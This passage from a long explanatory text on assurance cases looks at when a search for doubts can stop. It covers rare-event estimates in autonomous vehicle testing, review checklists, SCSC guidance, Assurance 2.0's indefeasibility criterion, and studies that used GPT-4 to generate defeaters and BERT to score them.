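The same 9,841 scenarios are therefore more than enough with 64 categories and far too few with 128. Roßberg and colleagues see this as contradicting the results of Hauer and colleagues, which suggested that the number of categories makes no difference. More categories probably require more scenarios because finer sorting produces rarer categories, as in the invented city. Roßberg and colleagues had to cut the number of simulations and treat the figures as approximations. They also know of no reliable way to choose the number of categories, and a team that wants to finish early has an incentive to choose few.

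### A billion miles of testing

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are. The last two rows of the table add the Good-Turing calculation.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
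| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0 | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | About 0% | About 99% |

If engineers fix every surprise they see, the first car may become very safe, while the second improves from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. Seeing every kind of surprise would take about 519 million miles for the first car and 1.2 trillion for the second, by the coupon collector calculation.

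The second world has a heavy tail, in which very rare kinds together make up a large share of all surprises. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that such a tail could make it impossible to reach safety by fixing failures as they turn up in driving. Good-Turing still works as a warning here, since 990 kinds seen once are a clear sign that the search is far from over, but the team has no practical way to bring the estimate down. The numbers are invented, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, so the argument shows what could go wrong without establishing how real roads behave.

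All three calculations assume that future driving resembles past driving, which may be false even without a heavy tail. Testing a fleet through a dry summer reveals little about how it handles ice, and no amount of driving in 2015 would have shown how cars respond to rented electric scooters. The first snowfall of the winter may also cause errors in every car in a city on the same morning, which would violate the assumption that events are independent.

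Software updates are a more frequent problem, because test evidence applies only to the version tested. If the acceptance criterion is one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, so a developer that updates its software every month would never finish testing any one version.

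The developer could replay old recordings through the new software, but would have to show that the recordings still represent what the new car will encounter. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance, including this kind of reuse. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

### Searching after release

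If testing can't find the rare kinds, the search has to continue once customers are using the cars. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe one possible argument that this can be done safely, in which the developer monitors the fleet aggressively for unusual scenarios and near misses and fixes each problem before something similar causes a loss. They add that the argument must deal with edge cases that affect many cars at once.

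UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, builds on this idea. It calls for a safety case that covers the product's whole life. UL sets no acceptable level of risk or pass mark, so the developer has to choose and defend its own. The third edition, released in March 2023, defines one preferred form of safety performance indicator more precisely. Such an indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim no longer holds as written.

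For example, a developer might claim that its cars brake unnecessarily less than once per 20,000 km, and then count such events across its fleet. The count will rise whether the cause is a road sign, a shadow or steam from a manhole, so the indicator can expose a false claim before anyone has thought of the scenario that triggers the braking. It works only for claims that someone has written down and events that the cars can record.

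ISO made a similar change when it added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition. Developers must now monitor cars in the field, and Betschinske and colleagues note that this includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026) describes monitoring after release as part of ISO 5083 too. Monitoring covers far more miles than a test fleet can, but other road users are exposed to whatever the tests missed.

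An incident in Austin, Texas, shows that counting new kinds of events is not enough. On January 12, 2026, a robotaxi came upon a stopped school bus with its red lights on and stop signs out. According to slides by Koopman (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "no", and the robotaxi drove past the bus, as did three human drivers.

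School buses are common, and the question suggests that the developer had already thought of this scenario, so a count of new kinds would probably not have included this incident. The mistake came from the person responsible for cases the car could not handle. Koopman calls remote assistants the industry's plan for edge cases, so a developer should also monitor their error rate, though one incident can't show how high it is.

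### Doubts do not arrive at random

A team reviewing an assurance case could apply the same calculations to defeaters. Suppose its rule is to stop after three meetings that produce nothing new. If every meeting had the same independent chance of producing a new doubt, three empty meetings would still be compatible with a chance as high as 63% that the fourth produces one. The team would need 59 empty meetings in a row to bring that upper bound below 5%.

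Even that is generous, because the people who propose doubts are not a random sample. They have similar training, they listen to each other, and they get tired, so 59 meetings of the same six engineers provide far fewer than 59 independent observations. If reviewers also share a list, nobody repeats a doubt that is already on it. Every doubt then appears once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next doubt will be new is 100%. The reviewers would have to write their lists separately, and the result would still apply only to doubts that similar reviewers might raise.

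A kind of driving scenario that rarely turns up in tests will also rarely turn up on the road if conditions stay the same, which limits the harm it can do. But how often reviewers mention a doubt is unrelated to how often it matters. If only one reviewer in a hundred asks whether the drone's battery monitor is calibrated, the monitor may still be wrong on every flight.

As with capture-recapture, the estimates are still useful as a reason to keep looking. If five reviewers work separately and most doubts appear on only one reviewer's list, a sixth reviewer will probably find more.

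Monitoring carries over better because it doesn't depend on sampling people. A team can choose an observable sign for each doubt it accepts and reopen the doubt if that sign appears. For instance, the householder who accepted the doubt about a mouse in the wiring can check for droppings near the cable.

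## Searching an argument element by element

Six engineers who can't think of any more doubts may still have missed some, so several researchers have tried to give reviewers a table to fill in, as FMEA does. An argument has no catalogue of failure modes, but once it is written down, reviewers can count its claims, inferences and pieces of evidence. They can then ask the same few questions about each one and stop when every question has an answer.

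### Fifteen cells

Suppose the drone's pilot writes her argument about the battery as five nodes: a claim, an inference, two pieces of evidence, and a context note identifying the flight. A reviewer asks three questions about each node, which gives a table of 5 × 3 = 15 cells.

| Node | Could it be false? | Could its source be unreliable? | Could it be out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the charge is sufficient to complete the flight | Cold halves what the battery can deliver | The pilot copied the claim from another drone's case | The drone now carries a heavier camera |
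| Inference: 90% is well above 60%, so the drone will get home | A headwind doubles the power needed | The rule comes from tests of a lighter drone | The battery has aged since those tests |
| Evidence: the monitor reads 90% | The pilot misread 50 as 90 | The monitor is uncalibrated | The pilot took the reading before a practice flight |
| Evidence: the planning software estimates 60% | The 60% covers only the outward leg | The software ignores climbing | The customer has added a stop |
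| Context: the flight follows this morning's plan | The pilot picked up the wrong plan | A trainee drew the route on an old map | The police have closed part of the route |

Suppose the pilot can answer all fifteen doubts. Her reader is a town official who must decide whether she may fly over a school playground. A drone with plenty of charge can still lose a propeller and fall on a child, so the pilot has argued for the wrong top claim. No cell covers this doubt, because the claim about the charge is true, comes from a reliable source and is up to date.

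She could change the top claim to "the drone is safe to fly over the playground" and keep the other four nodes. The propeller would then belong in the first cell, since it could make the new claim false. But that cell already has an entry about cold weather, so it looks finished. The argument needs a new branch about propellers, but the table only covers what is already in the argument.

A fourth question, "Is this what the reader needs to know?", would make 20 cells and cover the official's problem. But someone has to think of that question first, so this kind of search is limited by its list of questions.

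### Thirteen questions from Gdańsk

*Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) describes a systematic search for gaps in an assurance case. The reviewer starts at the top claim and works down, looking for defeaters at every step of the argument. The team then decides whether each defeater is critical enough to need action. If it is, they can repair the argument or add a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust a particular step.

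For example, a team may claim that a software function works because it passed tests that covered its requirements. A reviewer might object that the testing process is unreliable, that this kind of test is not enough for this function, or that users have reported errors that nobody fixed. The confidence argument would need a separate claim to answer each objection.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried the method on a draft assurance case from Kansas State University for a pump that delivers pain relief. The part on safety had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. The reviewer began with five questions:

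- Is the evidence wrong?
- Is there evidence against the claim?
- Is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim invalid?
- Is the rule valid but misused?
- Does the rule fail to apply in this situation?

It is easy to raise a doubt about anything, so the reviewer recorded only doubts that seemed credible, 127 in total. The reviewer soon found searching freely more efficient than using the five questions, which were hard to tell apart and too general to apply to particular claims. For example, a situation in which the claim fails is evidence against the claim, but it may also show that the rule does not apply there. This was one reviewer's experience, without a timed comparison, but it is an unfavourable first result for a method that depends on fixed questions.

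Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then grouped the 127 defeaters by similarity and turned the groups into a 13-item checklist. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Subject of the doubt | Items on the checklist | Defeaters | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 6 | 63 | The rule does not state everything it requires (22) |
| Premises | 5 | 56 | Unreliable premises (20) and unclear premises (20) |
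| Context | 2 | 8 | Necessary context is missing (6) |

The checklist was derived from the 127 defeaters, so all of them fit it. Similarly, the failure ratios in the lamp's FMEA could add up to one even if the analyst had missed a failure mode. A fair test would apply the 13 items to a different assurance case and count the serious defeaters that fit none of them. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński agree that the checklist still needs validation on real cases. The checklist has no item about whether the top claim is the right one, so it would not have helped the town official.

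Using the checklist would at least be feasible. Asking all 13 questions about each of the pump's 96 claims requires 1,248 answers, which would take about 21 hours at one minute each.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński hope that reviews and checklists will help keep a confidence argument complete, but they don't expect anyone to demonstrate complete confidence. They would have a team decide how much confidence each part of the argument needs, requiring more for critical hazards and tolerating some gaps elsewhere. They could not say whether 127 defeaters was high or low for a case of this size, because they had never done such a review before.

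### Guide words for arguments

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, wants authors to challenge an argument while they are still writing it. In *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC-159, 2021), the club's Assurance Case Working Group writes that a team can apply a full set of guide words to every part of the argument, as in a HAZOP, and stop when it has covered them all. The group adds that this shows "enough has been done" only if the set of guide words is complete.

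For such a set, it refers readers to Chinneck and Oakshott's *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)* (2021). "Six honest serving men" is Kipling's name for the question words what, why, when, how, where and who. Because each word is so general, the set can cover a great deal, but that generality is also why the Gdańsk reviewer gave up on general questions.

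Answering a challenge often means changing the argument, and the new version needs its own review. If the pilot answers the doubt about the headwind by adding a weather forecast as evidence, the table gains a row with three empty cells. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recognizes that this could go on forever. It advises authors to anticipate the next objection when they revise, so that the argument can soon resist any further significant challenge. It also admits that nobody can be certain an argument has reached this point.

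To help reviewers judge whether an argument is sufficient, the guidance refers to earlier work that lists four attributes to challenge: coverage, directness, dependence and robustness. Reviewers could usefully ask about these for the whole argument as well as its parts. For instance, a reviewer who asks about the coverage of the drone argument might notice that it covers only the battery.

The working group also gives a small example whose top claim is "All threats have been identified". A brainstorming session guided by keywords supports the claim, with the results in a register. One challenger objects that structured brainstorming is not a good approach, and the author replies that standards recommend it. Another produces a threat missing from the register, and the author replies that it isn't realistic where the system operates. Both challenges then count as defeated.

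Neither reply shows that the register is complete. A recommended method can still miss a threat, and this one may have just missed one. The reply about realism defends the claim only by narrowing "all threats" to "all realistic threats". The author would do better to make that change in the claim itself, as the working group recommends when counter-evidence turns up.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, makes this kind of challenge part of writing the safety case. The writer adds one level to the argument, looks for challenges to each element of that level, and deals with them before adding the next. Hawkins wants writers to look for significant challenges rather than pile up trivial ones. If they find none at some level, he considers that acceptable and a reason for more confidence. That is reasonable if they searched hard, but they could also find none because they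 were tired.

His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Going through the argument's elements raises the doubt that the log is incomplete. A confidence argument about how the team compiled the log addresses part of this doubt, and a system for users to report new hazards addresses the rest. The search showed where a hazard might be missing, but identifying the hazard took knowledge of pumps. Experience with earlier pumps had already revealed a missing hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

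### Doubts from a workshop

Another way to get a list of questions is to ask experts what could go wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. In the summer of 2020 they held two workshops, one on requirements and one on sensors and the monitors that check them, with participants from the MOD and its research laboratory and experts from the United States and Germany.

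The template for requirements is an argument that they are well-defined, complete and valid. The workshop led to a table of 18 likely defeaters for this argument, each with the parts it affects and some possible remedies. For example, engineers may be unable to trace a requirement to a particular part of a neural network, or the machine's decisions may sway an operator who is supposed to check them. Another defeater is that it is impossible to identify all hazardous events. The suggested remedy is to simulate possible accidents, which may well reveal more of these events but can't remove the doubt about whether all of them have been found.

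A team adds these doubts to its safety case by giving each source of doubt its own branch of the argument. Under the claim that the requirements are well-defined, it draws one branch for traceability, another for limited expertise, and so on. It then tries to turn each doubt into an ordinary claim supported by evidence. The original claim stands if every branch succeeds and the branches include all the doubts that matter.

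That condition needs its own justification, which this method calls a side-claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which the side-claim is that a review by qualified and experienced people identified the sources of doubt. They point out that someone could also doubt the review, perhaps because of who sat on the panel, but they warn against adding disproportionate complexity to deal with this. The search therefore stops at trust in a group of experts, though a reader can at least see this and ask who the experts were.

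Bloomfield and colleagues also report that every defeater from the workshops fit somewhere in the overall case, which gives them some assurance about its structure. This support is weak, because the participants were reviewing parts of these templates and would naturally raise doubts about those parts.

Some doubts fit in several branches of the argument. If engineers can't derive test cases from a requirement, the requirement may be badly defined, and it may also fail to describe the risk properly. Bloomfield and colleagues advise considering such a doubt in every branch it could affect. This makes the search more thorough, but it also repeats doubts, so a table with 40 entries may contain far fewer than 40 different ones.

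### Seven categories from six arguments

To find their questions, Gohar and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024 and followed citations. Many of the papers they found contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. Including the drone safety arguments their own team had written, they had six arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters, then agreed on common themes and arrived at seven categories with 38 types in total.

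| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Context | 5 | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Validity of evidence | 4 | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | 5 | The interference detector is not sensitive enough |
| Structure | 2 | The transmitter has no backup |
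| Adversaries | 1 | Someone jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | 3 | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

The 18 fallacies come from an earlier taxonomy, so almost half of the types have little to do with the six arguments. The last example in the table belongs to a type for "unknown unknowns". That type gives every unforeseen defeater a place in the taxonomy, much as the entry for "other" conditions does in the military list of failure modes, but it doesn't help anyone find such defeaters.

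Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy's categories overlap and that people who rely on existing literature may miss new kinds of risk. They also worry that reviewers who stick to the categories will be less creative. They applied the taxonomy to an assurance case for a system that authorizes drone flights, but they leave tests with users to future work.

Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, divides similar literature into four categories rather than seven, all of them kinds of uncertainty. She finds that most methods of identifying defeaters still require a lot of manual work, which is why she tries a language model. Both classifications can be useful, but their disagreement suggests that there is no standard list of defeater types that a reviewer could work through to the end.

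A taxonomy also doesn't determine how often to use it. Gohar and colleagues report practices ranging from one round of searching to repeated rounds, but they base this on two earlier papers, one by the same team, so it doesn't show how common each practice is. Aims also vary, from a broad search for risks to deliberate attempts to break the argument. Repeated rounds make more sense wherever answers change the argument, because a single round never examines those changes.

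### What a full table proves

A full table shows that someone wrote down an answer to every listed question about every node in the argument, which is relative completeness again, but it does not show whether the answers are good. Both the SCSC guidance and Hawkins consider the doubt that someone might modify an insulin pump after it leaves the factory. Hawkins answers it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. The SCSC guidance relies on the trustworthiness of patients, the absence of earlier reports, and checks within the pump that would probably detect tampering. The tests are stronger evidence than the absence of reports, but the table would be equally full with either answer.

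Better questions can make a completed table more useful. One of the 38 types that Gohar and colleagues list is a missing requirement, and a reviewer who asked about it might have realized that the town official needed to know more than the charge. But asking about all 38 types at each of the pilot's five nodes would require 190 cells, many of them pointless, since a type like the gambler's fallacy doesn't seem to apply to a meter reading.

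There is also no good evidence yet that filling in such a table helps people find more serious defeaters than they would without it. The Gdańsk reviewer's experience suggests the opposite, although the list used there had only five very general questions. Until someone runs a proper comparison, a sensible approach is to search freely first and then use the table to find nodes that the free search skipped. The pilot should start by asking the official what she has to decide.

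## Assurance 2.0: stopping when no credible doubt remains

The drone's pilot could fill in every cell of her table and still miss what the town official needed to know. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method of the same name that has no table to fill in. Under this method, the pilot may stop when she has dealt with every doubt raised and nobody has a credible doubt left that could change the decision to fly.

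Bloomfield and Rushby call a case that meets this standard indefeasible. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they describe indefeasibility as the "stopping criterion" for both the developers who build a case and the evaluators who judge it. An indefeasible case has no doubts that people noticed but left unresolved, and no important doubts that everyone overlooked. The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second is much harder.

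### From a stopped clock to a safety case

The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief, and philosophers generally accepted this until the early twentieth century. Russell gave the counterexample of Alice, who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Her belief is true and justified, but few people would say she knows the time. Gettier published two more examples in 1963. Rushby says in the slides *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* that all such examples combine bad luck with good luck. Alice's bad luck is that the clock has stopped, and her good luck is that she looks at it when it happens to show the correct time.

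One repair, proposed by Ramsey, requires a justified belief to come from a usually reliable process. Alice's belief might meet this requirement, because looking at a clock is usually reliable. Indefeasibility is stricter because it requires that no new information would make her revise her belief. Her belief fails this test, since she would revise it if she learned that the clock had stopped.

Nobody can check this requirement directly. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) writes that full knowledge requires omniscience, and the best people can achieve is well-justified belief. In his 2016 lectures, published in 2017, he therefore gives a more realistic version, in which engineers must be so sure they have considered every contingency that they "cannot imagine any" new evidence that would change their belief. He offers this as a standard for good justification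 rather than a definition of knowledge.

The realistic version is much weaker because it only requires that the pilot can't imagine such information, whereas whether the information exists depends on the drone, the battery and the weather. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write that a case stops being indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, that would disqualify the case for any real system, so only the weaker version is usable.

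### The claim that nothing is missing

In Assurance 2.0, the steps of an argument should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose a new light's bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. This strongly suggests that the light is OK, but something else could be wrong with it. Rushby objects to leaving such a gap because nobody knows how large it is. Engineers can't judge how much a missing condition matters if they know nothing about it, and if they did know something, it would be irresponsible to leave it out.

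The remedy is to add a side-claim that the bulb, switch and wiring are the only things to consider. For an argument that goes through a list of hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete. This makes completeness a claim in the argument, so it needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge it.

A list can be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a drone has two flight computers, either of which can fly it alone. An engineer might show that the drone is safe if only the first works and if only the second works. In their 2024 report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar example to point out a third case, in which both work but interfere with each other.

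The team has to support the side-claim with evidence about its hazard analysis, such as the method, how diligently people applied it, and how well it has worked before. Rushby cites this requirement to answer the possible objection that the side-claim assumes what the team has to prove. "This is not a trick," he writes. He is right that this approach helps a reviewer find the doubt, but evidence about the method is only indirect evidence about the list of hazards. HAZOP was an established method when Grindsted used it, and the later study of operating errors still led to 23 more changes.

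Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this in their 2022 report. They write that because nobody can know that a team has found every hazard, such an argument really means that "we know of no circumstances" in which the system is unsafe.

### Two defeaters and an electric light

The 2024 report uses the electrician's light to show what happens when someone attacks a side-claim. At first, the claims about the bulb, switch and wiring are true, and so is the side-claim that nothing else needs considering. The top claim, that the light is OK, is therefore true.

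A reviewer then adds the defeater that these three cases are not enough, without yet explaining why. Assurance 2.0 marks every claim as true, false or unsupported. An uninvestigated defeater makes its target claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that one. The side-claim and the top claim therefore both become unsupported, though nobody has found anything wrong with the light.

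The team investigates and finds a good reason for the doubt. The light works now, but soon the bulb could wear out, or the switch or wiring could fail. Any one of these would show that the original list was too short.

The electrician answers the worry that the bulb will soon wear out with a second defeater, that the bulb has a long life. The evidence is that it is an LED. This settles the worry about the bulb, but nobody has examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the first defeater remains open.

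| Claim | Before the challenge | After the first defeater | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bulb, switch and wiring are OK | True | True | True |
| Side-claim: nothing else needs considering | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Top claim: the light is OK | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| First defeater: the three cases are not enough | – | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The bulb will soon wear out | – | – | False |
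| The switch or the wiring will soon fail | – | – | Unsupported |
| Second defeater: the bulb has a long life | – | – | True |

If the electrician also showed that the switch and wiring will last, the first defeater would still be open under the report's rules, because ruling out three reasons for believing something doesn't make it false. There may be a fourth reason, such as a plan to cut off the building's electricity next month. To refute the defeater, the electrician would have to argue directly that no cases are missing, and that argument would need a side-claim that the list of future failures is complete.

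Similarly, a false claim lower in an argument leaves the claims above it unsupported, but they may still be true, just as a faulty monitor doesn't mean that the drone's battery is low.

The investigation shows that future failure is a valid concern, so the electrician has to revise the case. Bloomfield and colleagues went through this long investigation only to illustrate their rules. Normally they would accept straight away that the light could fail in the near future and change the case.

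### Closing a defeater

One way to close a defeater is to refute it by showing that its claim is false, as the LED did for the worry about the bulb. The original case then stands. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping the refuted defeater as a comment, because a later reviewer may have the same doubt.

If the defeater is right, the developers can change the case or the system. The electrician could redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The argument would then have one branch for the present and another for the future. If the defeater reveals a flaw in the system, the developers must change the system itself. They might add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and prevents harm. In either case, they then mark the defeater as addressed and describe what they changed, because the original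 doubt may make little sense beside the revised case.

The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. An accepted doubt counts as false when calculating which claims have support, although nobody has shown that it is false. The claims above it can then be true again.

A case is closed when it has no unsupported claims and no defeaters that still need one of these responses. Bloomfield and colleagues' tool, Clarissa/asce, can check this, although in May 2024 it couldn't yet handle refutations. People still have to judge whether a doubt is tolerable or a change has really dealt with a defeater, so a closed case can still be a bad one.

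### When a residual doubt is acceptable

Some doubts cannot be eliminated. Engineers may design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record the third fault as a defeater and accept it, rather than state an assumption that there will never be more than two, because this makes the concern more explicit.

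Whether a doubt is acceptable depends on its risk, which is the likelihood that it causes a failure multiplied by the harm the failure would do. Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts into three levels.

- A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold on its own. The team must eliminate it or reduce its risk.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. The team has to keep count, because 10 might be acceptable and 100 might not.
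- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them. An example is a code checker's warnings about programming style.

Suppose each of the pilot's minor doubts has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $10,000 crash, and she will tolerate an expected loss of $50 a year. Each doubt adds $1 a year to her expected loss, so she can accept 10 of them but not 100.

Real risks are harder to estimate. Programs that check code for errors leave some questions for people to answer, and people sometimes answer them wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be possible to collect statistics on how often this happens, but very hard to say what harm each mistake could do. For now, they leave experts to estimate the risks and set the threshold as best they can.

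Teams can't use this category for every doubt they fail to resolve. If engineers suspect that a step in their reasoning is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to investigate, because the consequences could be serious. Similarly, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) states that a case has failed to establish its top claim if a significant doubt remains that nobody can eliminate or mitigate.

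Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the probability that a claim is false. If the argument can fail only through its residual doubts, the claim can be false only if at least one of those doubts is true. The probability of that is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, so doubts of 1%, 2% and 0.5% give a limit of 3.5%. The limit holds only if the team has identified every residual doubt.

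### Running out of doubts

A team may run out of doubts because it has searched hard or because it lacks imagination. A pilot who has flown only on calm days will run out of doubts sooner than one who has lost a drone in a headwind. A full Baconian score is likewise easier to reach when the list of doubts is short. Gohar and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and reviewers' varying expertise can make the search for defeaters superficial.

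Clarissa/asce makes this harder to notice because it treats every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over having reviewers tick a box for each step, because a defeater can record why someone disagrees. But a step that nobody has read then looks the same as one that ten experts have read without objecting. As a partial fix, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that tools should lower the confidence in any claim that nobody has challenged. A developer could get around this by raising and refuting a few easy defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that poor records of how people find and resolve defeaters let people game audits and project false confidence.

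Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence is to have people argue the other side. Rushby thinks the most effective counterbalance to confirmation bias is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. However, external reviewers usually see a case only periodically, and mostly towards the end, so developers also need to challenge their own work as they go.

They can do this by asking whether their evidence would look the same if the claim were false. For instance, a team might claim that a system is reliable because it passed 1,000 tests. An unreliable system could also pass 1,000 tests if it failed many others. The team should therefore check that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and that nobody saw any other failures.

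Another option is a counter-case, in which a different team argues that the original claim is false. This team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. But if it works entirely independently, its argument may differ so much from the original that many of its defeaters are irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed counter-cases in 2020 but had not yet evaluated them. They also want independent evaluators to end their review with a written statement of how they explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the claim.

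These measures are useful because they have different people imagine what could go wrong. A second team may well think of the headwind. But two teams with similar training can share a blind spot, and the criterion sets no minimum number of teams or hours. It is much clearer about when a team must continue, since the team can't stop while any defeater is open.

In the 2016 lectures, Rushby considers the criterion credible only where the system and its surroundings are both predictable, as with traditional aircraft. Engineers understand the flow of air over a wing very well, and regulators require aircraft systems to be deterministic. A single adaptive program could in principle control an aircraft's flight surfaces from take-off to cruising altitude, but manufacturers use as many as 30 separately certified sets of rules because these are easier to predict.

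For less predictable systems, he suggests a narrower claim. A simple monitor can watch a complicated program and switch to a crude but dependable backup while the backup can still handle the conditions. The team can then stop once it has no credible doubts left about the monitor and the backup. This doesn't work if there is no safe backup. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. The pilot flying misinterpreted the situation and stalled the aircraft, which fell into the ocean, killing everyone on board.

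### The missing search method

Being unable to think of another doubt means more when people have searched well for doubts. The 2024 report covers how to record and assess defeaters, but Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic ways of finding them to a separate report they were preparing. Searches in October 2026 did not find that report, though it may exist under another title.

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended questioning whether each step is really deductive, which would lead a reviewer to the electrician's side-claim. By the time of the other report, they were also exploring ways to generate defeaters automatically. For example, software might recognise a claim of the form "A refines B" and propose defeaters based on common misuses of the word "refines".

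## Cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider: defeaters written by language models

People who search for doubts by hand eventually stop because they get tired or run out of ideas. A team that uses a language model can always ask for more doubts, so it needs another reason to stop.

In 2024, Khakzad Shahandashti tested GPT-4 Turbo by asking it 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation and then asking it to generate defeaters. Gohar and colleagues, whose taxonomy of defeaters appeared a year later, also reported preliminary success with language models.

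### 171 doubts about two industrial systems

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, tried the idea on two industrial assurance cases. One has 317 nodes and is for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other has 506 nodes and is for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. This system has to detect when the accelerator is losing too much of its beam, before the lost particles damage the machine.

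The researchers asked GPT-4 for defeaters to nine fragments of these arguments. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the data, lists three prompting strategies: background information, generic doubts, and challenges specific to the context. Each defeater had to state what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. Reviewers scored each part 0 if missing or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

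For example, one defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on the beam loss monitors. It scored 2 for what and 2 for where because it identified the system and the claim, but only 1 for why because it rested on an assumption that the monitors could fail. Another defeater, that the effectiveness of the car's radar and machine learning was "uncertain", scored 0 for where because it didn't identify any claim.

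These scores measure whether a doubt is specific enough to investigate. Viger's (2025) slides about the same work, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, give an example of a useless defeater: there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case. That is true of every argument and gives an engineer nothing to check. But a specific doubt can still be mistaken, so the developers of the two cases also judged the defeaters.

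| Judgement | Share of generated defeaters |
|---|---|
| Reviewers found all three parts specific | About 52% |
| Reviewers found it irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair | About 5% |
| Developers confirmed a reasonable doubt or an error | 25% |
| Practitioners in a user study added it to their cases | About 32% |

The third row amounts to about 43 of the 171 defeaters. That is a respectable result for arguments that specialists had already written, and it may be too low, because the developers were judging objections to their own work. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might also do better. (The follow-up counts 172 defeaters and two reviewers, while Viger's slides give 171 and three.)

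The study did not cover every node. Even if each of the 171 defeaters had attacked a different node, 652 of the 823 nodes would have had no defeater.

The last row comes from the user study, in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They found it especially useful as a sanity check after their own first pass. Viger reports that people alone identified about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%, but does not state what these are percentages of. If they are shares of one combined list, people and the model both found the other 47%. The formula for the two contractors' hazard logs then gives 23 × 30 / 47, or about 15 defeaters that neither found for every 100 on the list. This estimate is very rough and probably too low, because people and the model would both tend to find the obvious defeaters.

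### A program that scores defeaters

The reviewers often disagreed about the scores. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the cruise control, two reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than chance would predict, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of the defeaters in either case was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues wanted a program that would score defeaters consistently. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained classifiers to predict the "what" and "why" scores, using 74 defeaters, nearly all of which both reviewers had scored the same. Some versions also used the similarity between a defeater and the claim it attacked. For "where", the program only checked for a reference to a node, so a defeater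 that described the place in words scored 0.

The researchers tested the program on the other 92 defeaters, mostly ones on which the reviewers had disagreed, and report an average F1 of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program gives a score where it shouldn't or fails to give it where it should. Measured against one reviewer at a time, the program's F1 was only 0.43 to 0.69, so the higher figure seems to count a score as correct if it matches either reviewer.

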